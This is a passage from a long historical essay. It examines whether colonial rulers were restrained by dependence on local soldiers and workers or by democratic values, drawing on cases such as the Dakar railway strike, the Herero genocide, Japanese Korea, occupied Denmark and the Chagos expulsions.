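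Veterans in the Gold Coast had more effect in 1948. On 28 February, ex-servicemen, many of whom had fought in Burma, marched towards the governor's residence in Accra with a petition about pensions and jobs. The police shot three of them dead. Riots followed in the town, where people were already angry about high prices. A British commission then recommended a new constitution, and the colony became independent as Ghana nine years later. Britain had given West African veterans almost nothing after 1918, so its imperial tradition cannot fully explain this outcome. The veterans of 1948 had an association, and a nationalist party was ready to take up their cause.

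Some colonial veterans used their military experience in religious violence or in revolts against the empire they had served. During the partition of Punjab in 1947, former soldiers organised and led many of the bands that attacked people of other religions. Ahmed Ben Bella, whom France had decorated for bravery in Italy, became one of the leaders of Algeria's war of independence, which began in 1954.

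For most men the reward was a pension, and its value depended on the ruler keeping his word for decades. When its African colonies became independent, France froze their veterans' pensions while French veterans' pensions kept rising. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is France finally paying respect to its aging African soldiers?* reports that no African veteran received more than half as much as a French comrade. France no longer needed African recruits, and the veterans were now citizens of other countries with no vote in French elections. President Chirac corrected the rates in 2006, more than sixty years after the end of the Second World War.

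## Workers, and colonies that wanted land without them

Soldiers could bargain best in wartime, but a small number of dockers and railwaymen could stop a colony's trade in any year, because colonial economies depended on a few mines, ports and railway lines. From the mid-1930s, strikes broke out in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and in several ports of West and East Africa. In 1938 railway workers on temporary terms tried to shut down the line at Thiès, a junction east of Dakar in Senegal, and troops shot six strikers dead. Right-wing politicians in Dakar and Paris used the deaths to get rid of officials who had encouraged bargaining with African unions. Cooper (1996) finds in *'Our Strike'* that the labour movement was then almost dormant until the end of the Second World War.

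In January 1946 a strike by Dakar's dockers grew into a general strike that included civil servants, shop workers and market sellers. The governor-general admitted that he could not control it. Officials ended it by negotiating with one trade after another, and by February the strikers had won recognition for their unions, higher wages, and family allowances for government employees.

### The railway strike of 1947-48

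The railwaymen had stayed out of the general strike. In May 1946 they forced out their cautious union leader and replaced him with Ibrahima Sarr, a clerk. The railways of French West Africa then had 478 Europeans and 1,729 Africans on their permanent staff. Another 15,726 workers were "auxiliaries", who got no housing or allowances and could be fired for minor offences, though most served for years. Sarr's union demanded permanent posts for the auxiliaries and a single scale of pay and benefits for black and white railwaymen.

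In April 1947 the union struck for three days while the French president was visiting Senegal, and the government accepted both demands in principle. In August the railway's board rejected the agreement, though the government had appointed most of its members. The railway claimed that making about 2,000 auxiliaries permanent would more than triple its deficit. On 10 October some 17,000 railwaymen and 2,000 dock workers stopped work in five colonies. Three weeks later only 38 Africans were at work on the railways.

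The government could go without trains, force the strikers to work or replace them, and all three options were expensive. In mid-February 1948, four months into the strike, the main line from Dakar carried 43 percent of its usual goods and 12 percent of its usual passengers. Goods ran short across the colonies just as France was trying to get more exports from them.

The railway did not begin hiring replacements until November, and by February it had filled only a third of the posts on the lines still on strike. The navy flew a detachment to the Ivory Coast to work the docks, but the men had never driven the machinery and went home after a month, just as they were getting used to it. About 300 railwaymen came from France, but the drivers among them did not know the old steam locomotives, which the African drivers knew intimately. Cooper suggests this may have hastened the change to diesel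 engines, which made the Africans' knowledge of steam less valuable.

The government could also have put the strikers under military discipline, jailed their leaders or evicted families from railway housing. It discussed or threatened all of these but did very little. A court sentenced Sarr to twenty days in jail, which he never served. France had abolished forced labour only the year before, and Robert Delavignette, the head of political affairs at the colonial ministry, warned against seeming to go back on that. Cooper thinks the railway may also have feared that skilled men who lost their houses would never return. The government therefore held back partly because of its public commitments and partly because it needed the workers.

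Officials kept predicting that the strike would soon collapse. In January Pierre Pelisson, the chief labour inspector, concluded that African strikers could defend themselves better than French ones, because they had deeper roots and less pressing needs. Many strikers had relatives who farmed, and the union sent men back to their villages so there were fewer people to feed in the towns. The strike began as the harvest was ending. A cooperative close to the union had filled its stores beforehand, and merchants gave money, sheep and millet.

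The strikers had less success in widening the strike. Labour inspectors had negotiated with each trade separately since 1946, partly to prevent another general strike. Dakar's other unions, now busy with their own wage talks, gave money but did not stop work. The Ivory Coast railwaymen went back to work in early January. Pelisson credited this to Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the colony's leading politician, whose party had grown out of a group of cocoa planters and who had a harvest to transport.

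A new high commissioner, Paul Béchard, settled the strike in March 1948 because he thought dismissing the men would have unpredictable political consequences. He promised not to punish anyone for striking, raised wages by 20 percent and agreed in principle to take back all the auxiliaries. The railway could still favour the higher ranks in allowances and housing, and it paid nothing for the days on strike. In August and September it dismissed about 1,500 men after long negotiations with the union. Its first staffing plan had put as many as 5,000 jobs at risk.

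### How equal pay raised the cost of empire

After 1945 French governments described the colonies as parts of a single Greater France whose people had equal rights and duties. Sarr asked the government to apply this equality to wages. Officials found unequal pay hard to defend in principle, so they argued over dates, examinations and allowances instead.

The railwaymen's gains were expensive. By 1950 permanent staff made up more than 31 percent of the workforce, up from about 12 percent before the strike. A financial inquiry in 1952 estimated that auxiliaries' pay had risen by 77 percent since 1948, and it listed the cost of giving them permanent posts among the main reasons for the railway's high freight charges. African civil servants won a law on equal pay and benefits in 1950. In Cooper's account, such claims led French officials in the mid-1950s to reconsider the basis of their rule,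 because if the empire was one country, Africans could claim a French standard of living.

Workers' leverage had made them more expensive to rule, and France could end that expense by leaving. Leaving would also end the railwaymen's best argument, since an independent Senegal would not owe anyone French wages. One striker told Cooper's interviewers 47 years later that independence had not been the point of the strike. Sarr went into politics with Léopold Senghor, later Senegal's first president. The French had never imprisoned Sarr, but Senghor's government did so after independence.

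### Need and forced labour

Most people in French West Africa were farmers with no employer to strike against. When the government needed them as labourers, it often forced them to work. Cogneau and Mo quote an estimate that in 1925 men in six of the colonies did 20 million days of forced civilian labour, or 8.5 days for each eligible man. By their own count, conscript soldiers served around 7 million days that year, and army reservists worked about 1.5 million days in labour brigades.

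A ruler who needs workers badly may force them to work instead of offering concessions. Where workers are scarce, free workers can ask for high wages, so an employer saves more by compelling them. Workers' best protection is the chance to leave. Many men from the Ivory Coast and Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, went to work in the British Gold Coast for part of the year, some of them to avoid French conscription.

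The government needed both its road gangs in 1925 and its engine drivers in 1947, but it could compel the gangs much more easily. A guard can see whether a man is digging, but can't easily tell whether a driver is ruining an engine on purpose. By 1947 the government had also given up the legal power to force people to work, and the drivers had a union.

### Settlers who wanted the land

Rulers who used forced labour, brutal as it was, usually had some reason to keep the workers alive, but settlers often had none. The best-known explanation comes from the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe. His *The Settler Complex* (2013) treats land as the essence of settler colonialism. He writes that settlers usually tried at first to get the inhabitants to work for them, but soon gave up in most industries. Local people could escape easily because they had support all around them, and many died of diseases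 the settlers had brought. Settlers who wanted the inhabitants gone also had good reason not to depend on their work.

Settlers tended to blame their failure on the inhabitants, whom they called lazy and unreliable. Wolfe points out that this supposed defect disappeared once people were far from home. In Fiji, colonists replaced Fijians with indentured workers from South Asia. Recruiters meanwhile took Fijians to the sugar plantations of Queensland, where settlers did not want to rely on Aboriginal people. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, who founded New Orleans, advised the French crown to exchange local Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. The Indians could hardly escape from an island, and fear of the surrounding Indians would keep the Africans from running away in Louisiana.

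Settlers could replace the inhabitants' labour long before they had machines to do it. They brought slaves, convicts and indentured workers. In the American South, the government of Andrew Jackson's time uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws, and planters moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people onto the land to grow cotton. Wolfe considers these two halves of one process. The Indians occupied land that planters wanted, while slaves were valuable property, so their owners preserved them, though not kindly. The number of slaves kept growing after imports ended in 1808.

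Wolfe's idea of eliminating a people includes more than killing them. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families to bring them up as white. The United States counted people's degree of Indian "blood" when it divided reservation land among individual owners. Both policies reduced the number of people who could claim the land as members of a nation.

Australia is a good test of this account because settlers needed Aboriginal workers much more in some regions than in others. *Australia Day* (Wolfe, 2016) traces the seizure of the land to British industry's demand for raw materials. In the south-east, the main one was wool. Sheep need a lot of grass and few shepherds, and Britain was already sending convicts who could do the work. Settlers in the south-east drove Aboriginal people off the grasslands and killed many of them in massacres they called "dispersal".

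Wolfe lists the cattle industry as an exception. On the big cattle stations of the north, owners relied on Aboriginal stockmen who knew the country. Settlers there also killed many people in the early years, but the owners then let Aboriginal families stay on their own land, gave them rations and paid them little or nothing. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen walked off Wave Hill station in the Northern Territory. In the same year a federal tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen must receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Many owners then dismissed their stockmen and sent the families away, because their labour now cost more and fences and helicopters were reducing the number of men a station needed.

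*World Turned Outside*, a critical article in Historical Materialism, describes how scholars of settler colonialism distinguish settler colonies by their drive for land instead of labour. One colony could have both an economy based on taking land and one based on exploiting labour, as Australia did. In South Africa, settlers took most of the land and depended on Africans to work their farms and mines.

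### The Herero and German South West Africa

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the colonists wanted the Herero's land, and many also wanted their labor. The Herero were cattle herders who had come into conflict with German settlers over land and water, and German law discriminated against them. In January 1904 they revolted and killed about 150 settlers. *Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People* (German History in Documents and Images) reports that the colony's 766 German troops could not suppress the revolt, so Germany sent another 14,000. Their commander, Lothar von Trotha, took over the war from the governor, Theodor Leutwein.

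Leutwein wanted to defeat the Herero without destroying them. RallyPoint's *Herero and Namaqua Genocide* quotes him calling their destruction "a grave mistake from an economic point of view". The colony needed them as cattle breeders, he wrote, "and especially as labourers". The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani concludes that most of the opposition to annihilation came from officials who saw the Herero as a source of labour.

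Trotha ignored this argument. In August 1904, after a battle near the Waterberg plateau, his troops pursued the Herero into the Omaheke desert, where large numbers died. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, proposed showing mercy to the survivors and taking them back. Estorff wrote that Trotha refused because he wanted to exterminate them.

On 2 October Trotha declared in a written order that the Herero were no longer German subjects. The order required German troops to shoot or expel all Herero men, according to *The great General of the Kaiser*. Some writers have denied that the order existed or have played it down, but the Botswana National Archives hold the authentic text. Two historians have now published further evidence, the general's war diary, as The Namibian reports in *Trotha's Diary Records Genocidal Intent*.

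Chancellor Bülow, who had no authority over the army, advised Emperor Wilhelm II that Trotha's conduct was contrary to Christian principle, economically devastating and damaging to Germany. The emperor withdrew the order after a public outcry, and it is impossible to tell which of these reasons moved him most. German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order* estimates that the Germans killed 80 percent of the Herero. They put the survivors in forced labour camps, where many more died of disease, malnutrition and overwork. The Nama, a neighbouring people who rose against the Germans later in 1904, also died in large numbers in the fighting and the camps. In 2021 the German government recognised the killings as genocide.

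Leutwein was right that the colony needed workers, but this did not save the Herero. Trotha did not plan to farm there, so he lost nothing if the farms had no labourers. Being needed protects people only if those who need them can restrain the army. Trotha's troops also came mostly from Germany, so he depended less on local soldiers than colonial commanders usually did. After the killing, the colony's need for labour led to more coercion. In 1907 the government required Africans to carry passes and barred them from owning land or cattle without its permission, which left most of them little choice but to work for Germans. Employers also recruited Ovambo workers from the far north.

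### A model of when killing pays

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, set out a model of the economic motive. Two groups live in one country, and one of them wins power. The government's income has two parts. T is the tax on what people produce, which falls if some of them die or flee. E is income from natural resources such as oil, which does not. Fear of another revolt, or pressure from abroad, obliges the winners to give the losers some of this income. The number λ (lambda) measures how much: at 1 each loser gets an equal share, and at 0.5 half of one. The winners can reduce what they owe by killing losers or driving them out, which the model treats alike, but they then lose the tax those people paid. Removing them can pay only if

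λ > T / (T + E)

The right-hand side is the share of the government's income that comes from people's work. The condition holds more easily when that share is smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of a country's 100 people belong to the winning group, that everyone pays 1 in tax, and that λ is 0.8. If oil brings in 20, the government has 120. An equal share for the 40 losers would be 48, so the winners must give them 80% of that, or 38.4, and keep 81.6. Without the losers the government would have only 80, so the winners are slightly better off leaving them alone. If oil brings in 100, the winners keep 136 out of 200, but they would have 160 without the losers.

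In Esteban and colleagues' model, the gain per victim rises with the number of victims, so rulers who kill at all will kill as many as outsiders let them. The model also implies that pressure to share income fairly can make killing more attractive, and that the less productive group is the likelier victim. The model's revenue term, E, covers any public revenue that needs little labour, which would include revenue from automated work.

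Their evidence comes from the period after the Second World War. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killings, but none of 23 wars between states did. In the model, this difference arises because a defeated foreign population has no claim on the victor's budget. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015), the published version, reports that data on countries and ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. This is evidence that resource income makes mass killing more likely, but not that rulers made the calculation in the model. The model also treats each group as a single decision-maker and leaves out hatred and revenge, and it does not fit Trotha's motives well.

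To fit settler colonies, the model has to count occupying land as a claim on its income. Settler governments usually gave the inhabitants almost none of their revenue, so λ was close to 0, and without this change killing should not have been profitable. But Aboriginal and Herero herders and hunters did not depend on a government for their share. They already lived on the land, and settlers could take it only by moving, confining or killing them. With the change, the model describes the settler case well, because the pasture could earn money without its former owners.

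### Valued labour and murderous treatment

The model does not explain why some rulers killed the workers they lived off. *Extractive Labor (2024)* compares early colonialism in Peru with the territory that became the United States and rejects the idea that eliminating people and exploiting their labour are opposites. It argues that colonisers used race to mark some workers as disposable and profited by using up those workers' lives.

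From 1573 the Spanish made villages across a wide area of Peru send one in seven of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica, where dust and fumes killed many of them. The Spanish crown depended heavily on the silver, but losing a miner cost it little, because his village had raised him at its own expense and had to send another man if he died. Caribbean sugar planters likewise worked slaves so hard that deaths exceeded births for as long as ships kept bringing more. Britain's African carriers in the First World War were just as easy to replace.

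A worker's life is safer when the person who decides how to treat him would have to pay to replace him. Often somebody else would have to pay. South West Africa was short of labour after 1904, but the army that ran the camps did not have to make up the shortage.

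## Did democratic values or dependence restrain empires?

Chancellor Bülow argued to the emperor that Trotha should be stopped because extermination was unchristian and would ruin the colony. Most cases of imperial restraint are similarly ambiguous, because decency and self-interest both favored it. The two motives can be separated only in cases where they conflicted.

If democratic values restrained empires, a democratic metropole would be expected to hold back even where it did not need local cooperation, because belief in rights and shame at cruelty do not depend on whether people are useful. If dependence restrained them, dictatorships would also be expected to hold back wherever they needed cooperation. Here, a metropole counts as democratic if an elected parliament controlled its government, even if its colonial subjects could not vote.

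| | Ruler needed local cooperation | Ruler needed little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic metropole | Britain in India, 1917–47: self-government in stages, with shootings and mass arrests | Britain in the Chagos Islands, 1968–73: expulsion of everyone, without killing. Settlers in Australia: seizure of the land, with many massacres |
| Undemocratic metropole | Japan in Korea, 1938–45: promises of schooling and seats in parliament, with forced labour. Germany in Denmark, 1940–43: an elected government left in place | Germany and its Soviet prisoners, 1941–42: death of most of them. The German army and the Herero, 1904: extermination |

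The table's two rows should differ if democratic values restrained empires, and its two columns should differ if dependence on local collaborators did. In these cases the columns differ more, though several entries need qualifying.

### Japan in Korea

Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, the appendix to MacDonald's study of colonial warfare, records that Japan targeted civilians in its war against Korean guerrillas from 1907 to 1910. After annexation, generals and admirals governed Korea, and the parliament in Tokyo had little control over them. Under the first governor-general, Terauchi Masatake, military police kept order and could flog Koreans but not Japanese, and even schoolteachers wore swords.

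Japan needed Koreans less than Britain needed Indians. In the late 1930s nearly a quarter of a million Japanese held government and professional posts in Korea, which had about 22 million people. France governed 17 million people in Vietnam with about 3,000 French officials. The figures do not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is very large.

On 1 March 1919 Korean religious leaders and students declared independence in Seoul, and marches, most of them peaceful, spread across the country for about two months. Police and soldiers fired on crowds, and in the village of Cheam-ni soldiers shot men they had gathered in a church and set the building on fire. The Japanese colonial government counted 553 dead. A Korean nationalist history published the next year put the figure at about 7,500.

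Japan then changed its policy. In August the prime minister, Hara Takashi, sent a new governor-general, Admiral Saitō Makoto. Saitō replaced the military police with civilian police, abolished flogging, took away teachers' swords and allowed Korean newspapers to publish. He also set up local advisory councils and courted wealthy and educated Koreans. But he raised the number of police to about 20,000 and did not give Korea a parliament.

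Japan's 1919 reforms in Korea fit both the dependence and the democratic-values explanations. The protests had shown that ruling by flogging was expensive. But Hara also led Japan's first government formed mainly from an elected party, foreign missionaries had publicised the shootings, and Japanese diplomats in Paris had just asked for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant. Something similar happened in British India that year. General Dyer's troops fired on the crowd at Amritsar six weeks after the declaration of independence in Seoul, and the British parliament passed the Government of India Act in December. Britain, a democracy, gave more than Japan did, since Indians got elected ministers in the provinces.

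The 1940s are a better test, because by 1940 Japan's political parties had dissolved themselves and the army dominated the government. Full-scale war with China, from 1937, had made Korean manpower valuable. Japan accepted Korean volunteers from 1938, decided in 1942 to conscript Koreans and called up the first in 1944. More than 100,000 Koreans served as soldiers, and about 700,000 went to work in Japan's mines and factories, many under compulsion. During these years officials planned compulsory primary schooling for Korean children from 1946. In the spring of 1945 Japan passed a law giving Korea 23 of the 466 seats in the lower house, elected by men who paid a fairly high tax. Korea would have had well over a hundred seats in proportion to its population. Japan surrendered before holding an election under this law.

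Fujitani's *Race for Empire* compares Koreans in Japan's army with Japanese Americans in the US army. The United States had imprisoned the Japanese Americans' families in camps and then recruited soldiers from those camps. Fujitani finds that the two governments became increasingly alike during the war. Both moved from open contempt to what Fujitani calls "polite" racism, which professed equality while continuing to discriminate. A democracy and a military regime changed in the same direction under the same pressure, which is good evidence that dependence restrained them. However, the Americans had far fewer men to gain by recruiting, and probably cared more about how the camps looked to the world.

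Japan's need for Koreans also made its rule harsher. From the late 1930s officials drove the Korean language out of schools, pressed families to take Japanese-style names and closed the two main Korean newspapers. The army forced many Korean women into its brothels. Japan made its heaviest demands on Koreans and its largest promises to them of the colonial period within a few years of each other, much as Punjab received both signing bonuses and recruitment quotas in 1918. Japan gave up little by making these promises, because it put off nearly all of them. It also had to compete with the Allies' 1943 declaration that Korea would in due course be free.

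### Germany in Denmark

Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940. The Danish government gave in within hours, and Germany promised not to interfere in the country's internal affairs. The king, parliament, courts, police and even a small army stayed in place. The German foreign ministry dealt with its Danish counterpart as if Denmark were independent. A civilian staff of roughly a hundred Germans was enough to supervise the country.

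Hitler's government had no respect for elections, but it wanted Danish food and a quiet country that tied down few troops. Danish farmers sold Germany enough butter, pork and beef to feed several million people, by German estimates. To keep its position, the Danish government also interned communists, censored the press and in 1941 joined Germany's pact against international communism. But it would not accept laws against the Jews, and German diplomats in Copenhagen warned Berlin that such laws would end cooperation. In March 1943 Denmark held a free parliamentary election, in which the Danish Nazi party won about 2 percent of the vote.

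The arrangement collapsed that summer. As sabotage increased and strikes spread through several towns, Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and impose the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and stopped functioning on 29 August, and the German army declared martial law. On 8 September Werner Best, Germany's chief representative, proposed deporting the Jews. Police raided their homes on the night of 1 October. A German official had leaked the date, so Danes had already hidden most of the Jews, and fishermen ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500.

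The raid came a month after Danish ministers stopped cooperating, which is the strongest sign that their cooperation had protected the Jews. The Danes still had some leverage, because Germany needed their food and Danish civil servants kept the ministries running. When workers in Copenhagen went on strike against a curfew in the summer of 1944, German forces cut off the city's water and power and killed about a hundred people, but then eased the curfew and took a hated Danish auxiliary corps off the streets.

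Nazi ideology complicates this case, because the Nazis regarded Danes as a kindred Germanic people and Poles as an inferior one. Germany took food and more than a million workers from Poland too, but it got them by terror, and it shot tens of thousands of educated Poles. It needed things from both countries but offered a bargain only to Denmark. Undemocratic rulers also have values, and in Denmark the Nazis' values favoured restraint.

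Germany's treatment of captured Soviet soldiers is a useful case because its need for them changed while its beliefs did not. The Nazis ranked them near the bottom of their racial scale. In 1941 the German army took more than three million Soviet prisoners and gave them little food or shelter. About two million were dead by February 1942. By then the plan for a short war had failed and German industry was short of labour. Hitler had agreed in the autumn to use the prisoners as workers, and from the spring of 1942 their death rate fell. The end of winter and the deaths of the weakest men must explain part of the fall, and more than a million prisoners died later in the war. The prisoners had no leverage, since none of them could refuse to work and live, and their usefulness gave them only a better chance of being fed.

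### Democracies that needed nobody

Settlers in Australia took land and killed many of its owners under elected colonial parliaments, so democracy alone did not restrain them. But this is a hard test for democratic values, because the voters were the people who wanted the land. The values explanation is more plausible for voters far away. In 1837 a committee of the House of Commons condemned what British settlers were doing to native peoples across the empire. Once the Australian colonies governed themselves, from the 1850s, the British government had little power to act on such opinions.

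The Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, had no settlers. In the 1960s Britain agreed to let the United States build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. About 1,500 people lived on the islands, most of them descended from slaves and plantation workers. Neither government had any use for the islanders. A senior British official wrote in 1966 that there would be "no indigenous population except seagulls". Officials described the islanders to the United Nations as temporary workers, which spared Britain the duties it owed to a colonial people. Between 1968 and 1973 Britain closed the plantations, stopped islanders who had travelled abroad from coming home and shipped the rest to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many lived in poverty.

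Britain later paid the islanders some compensation. In 2000 the High Court in London ruled that the law behind the removal was unlawful, but in 2004 the government again barred the islanders from returning, using a royal order that needed no vote in parliament. Britain did not kill the islanders, and no official seems to have considered it. Beliefs about what a government may do set that limit, but they did not save the islanders' homes, partly because voters and newspapers could not object to the removal when officials had concealed the islanders from them.

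### The case for democratic values

George Orwell, who had been an imperial policeman in Burma, made one of the best-known arguments about British restraint. In *Reflections on Gandhi* (1949), he suggests that Gandhi saw everything in terms of his struggle against the British and did not understand totalitarian government. Orwell thought Gandhi's constant ability to "command publicity" mattered more than British forbearance, because his method depended on the world hearing him and being aroused. Without a free press and the right of assembly, Orwell argued, a leader cannot appeal to outsiders, start a mass movement or even make his intentions known to his opponent. He asked whether there was a Gandhi in Russia then, and if so, what he was accomplishing.

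He added that even if every Russian took up civil disobedience at once it would make no difference, to judge by the famine in Ukraine. In 1932 and 1933 Stalin's government took so much grain from Ukrainian farmers that several million people starved. The government badly needed the grain, and many farmers had resisted giving it up. This is a serious counterexample to the simple claim that rulers spare the people they need. With police in the countryside and guards at the republic's borders, the Soviet state could compel the farmers so easily that their work gave them almost no power.

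Orwell attributed British restraint to Gandhi's usefulness as well as to British values. He wrote that the gentle handling of Gandhi was "due partly to the feeling that he was useful", because in every crisis Gandhi tried to prevent violence, which in British eyes meant preventing any effective action. Conservatives became really angry with him only when, as in 1942, his non-violence got in the way of the war against Japan. Orwell also recalled that British officials liked and admired Gandhi, and he was certain that a Churchill government would have acted differently from Attlee's in 1947. If he was right, the beliefs of the party in power affected the outcome, since Britain would have depended on Indians just as much under either man.

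The political theorist Hannah Arendt, a refugee from Nazi Germany, put the point more starkly in *On Violence* (1970). She wrote that if Gandhi's strategy had met Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or even prewar Japan instead of England, the result would have been "massacre and submission". The closest test is Korea in 1919, where a largely peaceful mass movement opposed Japanese rule. There was a massacre, and Korea stayed under Japanese rule until 1945. But Japan also made concessions, which Arendt's remark does not allow for.

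Arendt thought that England in India and France in Algeria had good reasons for restraint, because a country that rules by violence abroad risks losing constitutional government at home. This seems to give citizens of a democracy a real, selfish motive to stop, even if they have no sympathy for the colonised. Algeria is a weaker example of restraint, though, because MacDonald classes the French war there as a mass killing in an appendix, meaning the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years.

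Statistical work on decolonisation supports part of the case for values. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, examined conflicts between imperial states and their colonies on the way to independence from 1900 to 1994. They found that democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to go to war with their colonies. Whether the colony itself was democratic made no significant difference, although the usual theory of peace between democracies requires both sides to be democratic.

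Goldsmith and He then asked which part of democracy produced the effect. They compared limits on the executive, the influence of mass politics and competition between parties, and found that limits on the executive mattered most, so the result does not rest mainly on public sympathy. A prime minister who must persuade a parliament to pay for a war can find it hard to start one, whatever the members think of the rebels. Goldsmith and He also found that war was more likely where a colony was nearly as powerful as its ruler, and less likely where the empire was in decline. The link with decline suggests that governments let go out of weakness as well as principle. Since only about a dozen states held colonies in these years, a few governments, such as the Portuguese dictatorship that fought in Africa from 1961 to 1974, may account for much of the difference.

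Democracies existed long before they showed restraint in colonial wars. Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, found that democracies at first sight fought more colonial wars than other states, but that this link disappears after controlling for other influences. Only after the Second World War did democracies fight fewer colonial wars than non-democracies. Ravlo and colleagues suggest that Europeans may have come to see non-European peoples differently. Similarly, Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization*, treat the end of the empires as part of a global shift in values. Szostak, in *Unprecedented Development*, also argues that democratic institutions carried the public's growing doubts about empire into policy. On this view, elections turn whatever voters believe into policy, and most voters before 1945 believed in empire.

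Kenya gives a clear example of democratic values restraining an empire. In March 1959 guards at Hola, a British detention camp for suspected members of the Mau Mau rebellion, beat eleven prisoners to death. Officials first blamed the drinking water, but an inquest exposed the beatings, and members of parliament from both main parties attacked the government. Iain Macleod, who became colonial secretary that October and sped up independence for several African colonies, later said Hola had convinced him that the old methods could not continue. The rebellion was over by then, and Britain needed nothing from the prisoners.

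### How democracies fought

The evidence on conduct in war is much less favourable to democracies. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) examines 193 cases of a state taking part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. The colonial power targeted civilians in 76 percent of them, most often by burning villages, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. MacDonald found no significant link between targeting civilians and how democratic the colonial power was, on either of two measures of democracy. Eight of the colonial wars since 1945 involved mass killing. France fought four of them and the Netherlands one, while Portugal fought two and the Soviet Union one. *Restraint or Propellant?* reports that in wars between states from 1900 to 2003, democracies were more likely than other governments to kill over 50,000 noncombatants.

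These results are compatible with those of Goldsmith and He, who studied whether a war broke out, while MacDonald looked only at cases where one did. Democracies may have been more willing to give up a colony without a war, but no gentler once they had decided to fight for it.

British conduct in South Africa suggests that democratic values protected white enemies more than African ones. During the war of 1899 to 1902 against the Boers, white settlers of mostly Dutch descent, thousands of Boer civilians died in British camps. Liberals in Britain protested, and officials tried to improve the camps. The cabinet also banned expanding bullets, partly out of concern for an international agreement. Four years after the war, colonial forces suppressing a Zulu rebellion used such bullets without objection and drove starving women and children back into the bush. The contrast fits well with MacDonald's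 main model, in which a colonial power was 46 percentage points more likely to target civilians if it saw its enemy as racially different. That estimate is unstable, however, because 89 percent of the wars were between racially different opponents, and the effect loses significance in some versions of the model.

Colonial officials clearly expected the public at home to mind their violence. In reports, they called massacres "battles" and wrote that executed prisoners had died trying to escape. One French official complained that people in France got "upset a little too quickly". Shame was enough to make officials hide what they did, but not necessarily enough to make them stop.

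MacDonald's figures also count against a simple dependence explanation. Under indirect rule, where officials relied heavily on local rulers, colonial powers were 34 percentage points more likely to target civilians than under direct rule. MacDonald argues that officials who needed local allies were afraid to control them. When the town of Satiru in northern Nigeria rebelled in 1906, British officials stood by as local levies massacred its residents. But direct rule depended on local people too. The government of India used Indian regiments and police against the rebellions of 1921 and 1942, and MacDonald finds that it did not target civilians in either. The comparison is therefore between collaborators under close command and collaborators with power of their own. An empire's need for allies gave those allies leverage, which they could use to win the freedom to attack their enemies.

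In most versions of the analysis, states with greater military capabilities were somewhat less likely to target civilians, though the result is usually borderline statistically significant. A strong ruler may kill less because he has less to fear. This does not mean that he will take less from people or grant them more. Britain removed the Chagos islanders from their homes to make way for an American military base.

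### Values, need, rivals and cost

In *Independence on a Silver-Platter*, Zeleza (1986) rejects the idea that Africa became free through a "change of heart" among its rulers. Some historians had argued that British officials had planned African independence by 1947 and that nationalists had been little more than a nuisance. They included Robinson himself, who with William Roger Louis pointed to America's tradition of opposing colonialism. Zeleza replies that Britain sent 50,000 troops to Kenya, which suggests it was not eager to leave, and compares the dispute to the older debate over whether humanitarians ended slavery or slaves' resistance helped make it unprofitable.

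This is a good argument against the idea that independence was a planned gift, but it does not explain why Britain changed course after eleven detainees were killed at the Hola camp in 1959, when it had already defeated the Mau Mau rebellion. Yet Britain might have cared less about those deaths if the rebellion had not shown how hard it would be to keep ruling Kenya by force.

Dependence and values together explain more of the record than either does alone. Dependence strongly influenced when rulers made concessions, while their values shaped much of what they could imagine offering. Britain, France and Japan all made large offers to subject peoples during or just after the world wars, when they needed soldiers, workers and calm. Britain offered self-government on the pattern of Canada and Australia. France, which held that colonial subjects could become French, offered citizenship. Japan,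 which claimed that all the emperor's subjects were one family, offered a few seats in a common parliament. Germany let the Danes vote, but its leaders could not imagine an honourable place for Poles and offered them none. Britain's change of course after Hola is an exception, because conscience also affected its timing.

Rival powers and expense also restrained empires. The Netherlands, a democracy, fought two campaigns to recover Indonesia between 1947 and 1949 and captured the leaders of the new republic. It gave way at the end of 1949, after the United Nations condemned the second campaign and the United States threatened to cut off the aid that was rebuilding the Dutch economy. In April 1961, during the Algerian war, the French president Charles de Gaulle told journalists that Algeria cost France more than it brought in and that decolonisation was in France's interest. Equal pay for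 African workers had already made French West Africa more expensive to rule. American pressure and budget deficits gave the colonised no leverage of their own, though their strikes and wars had added much to the cost of empire.

### Why the verdict is uncertain

The two-by-two table holds seven cases chosen because historians know them well, and choosing others could change its conclusion. Adding Stalin's Ukraine, for example, would weaken the pattern in the left-hand column. The causes also changed together. Total war made colonial soldiers valuable and widened democracy at home in the same years. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all adult men and many women, partly in recognition of their war service. After 1945 the European empires faced heavy debts, stronger nationalist parties, American disapproval and voters less attached to empire, all at once. With about a dozen empires, no statistical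 method can reliably separate so many influences.

The most useful comparison would follow one ruler and one people as the ruler's need for them changed but the ruler's beliefs did not. The Soviet prisoners come close, but they lived under a dictatorship. For a democracy, the best example may be the Aboriginal stockmen of northern Australia, whose work lost its value to the station owners in the late 1960s. Beliefs changed there too, but in the stockmen's favour, so the two explanations predict opposite results. In 1967 more than nine in ten Australian voters approved a constitutional change letting the federal government make laws for Aboriginal people, who were about one percent of the population and too few to force the change themselves. The vote did not stop owners from sending families away, and the government gave the Gurindji a lease on part of their land only in 1975, nine years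 after they had walked off Wave Hill. Public sympathy brought rights and, for some people, land, but too slowly to keep many families in the places where their labour had let them stay.

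## Replacing local soldiers with machines

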